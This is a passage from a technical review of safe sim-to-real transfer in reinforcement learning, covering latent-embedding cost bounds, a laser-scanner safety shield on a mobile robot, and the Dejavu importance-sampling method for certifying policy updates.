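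Another approach bounds the gap itself. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a list of numbers $z$ and limits the policy's expected safety cost to

$$d + L_c\,\lVert z^* - \hat z\rVert$$

where $d$ is the limit that held in training, $z^*$ describes the real system, $\hat z$ is the estimate from real data and $L_c$ is the fastest rate at which cost can change with $z$. More real data should improve the estimate and tighten the bound. But developers have to know $L_c$, and the real system has to be one that the list can describe. Liu and colleagues' model-free reference governor relied on a similar constant.

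A shield can transfer to new conditions more easily if it depends on few things that change. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports on a mobile robot whose shield uses only local distance readings from a laser scanner. Over 18 real runs, the robot succeeded in 61.1% with or without the shield, while the share of runs with a collision fell from 27.8% to zero with it. If no run counted as both a success and a collision, the shield turned five failures with collisions into failures without them. Eighteen runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of about 15%. Any stronger claim depends on the formal verification, which holds only while the sensors are properly calibrated.

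Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, remove the simulator from the guarantee altogether. Their method, Dejavu, starts with a policy that already operates safely in the real environment. Developers train a replacement in simulation and, before it ever acts, estimate its safety cost from the old policy's real runs:

$$J_C(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^t \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}\right) c_t\right]$$

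Here $\pi$ is the old policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the new one, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ is a discount. The product is a likelihood ratio for the actions in a run. Developers can compute this ratio exactly, unlike the ratio for weather or street scenes, because both policies are programs that give a probability for each action. Dejavu then computes an upper confidence bound on the cost and deploys the new policy only if the bound is below the permitted limit. If the simulator is poor, the candidate policies it produces need more real data to pass or never pass, but the guarantee is no weaker.

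The guarantee covers an unlimited series of updates. Each test has some chance of approving an unsafe policy, so Tangri and Calliess cap the total chance of this error and divide it among the tests. In the simplest version, with a total of 5%, the first test is allowed 2.5%, the next 0.83% and the next 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

"Safe" here means that the average discounted cost stays under a limit, so some harm is still possible. The guarantee requires the real environment to stay the same between collecting the data and using the new policy. The hardest condition to meet is a known upper limit on the product of the ratios between the new and old policies' action probabilities. If the new policy were 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions in a run, the product would be almost 14,000. Dejavu caps the product, but if the true product exceeds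 the cap, the cost estimate can be too low, making the policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess therefore suggest keeping the new policy close to the old one during training. A safety function that replaces actions outright would often violate the upper-limit condition, because the old policy may never have taken the replacement action.
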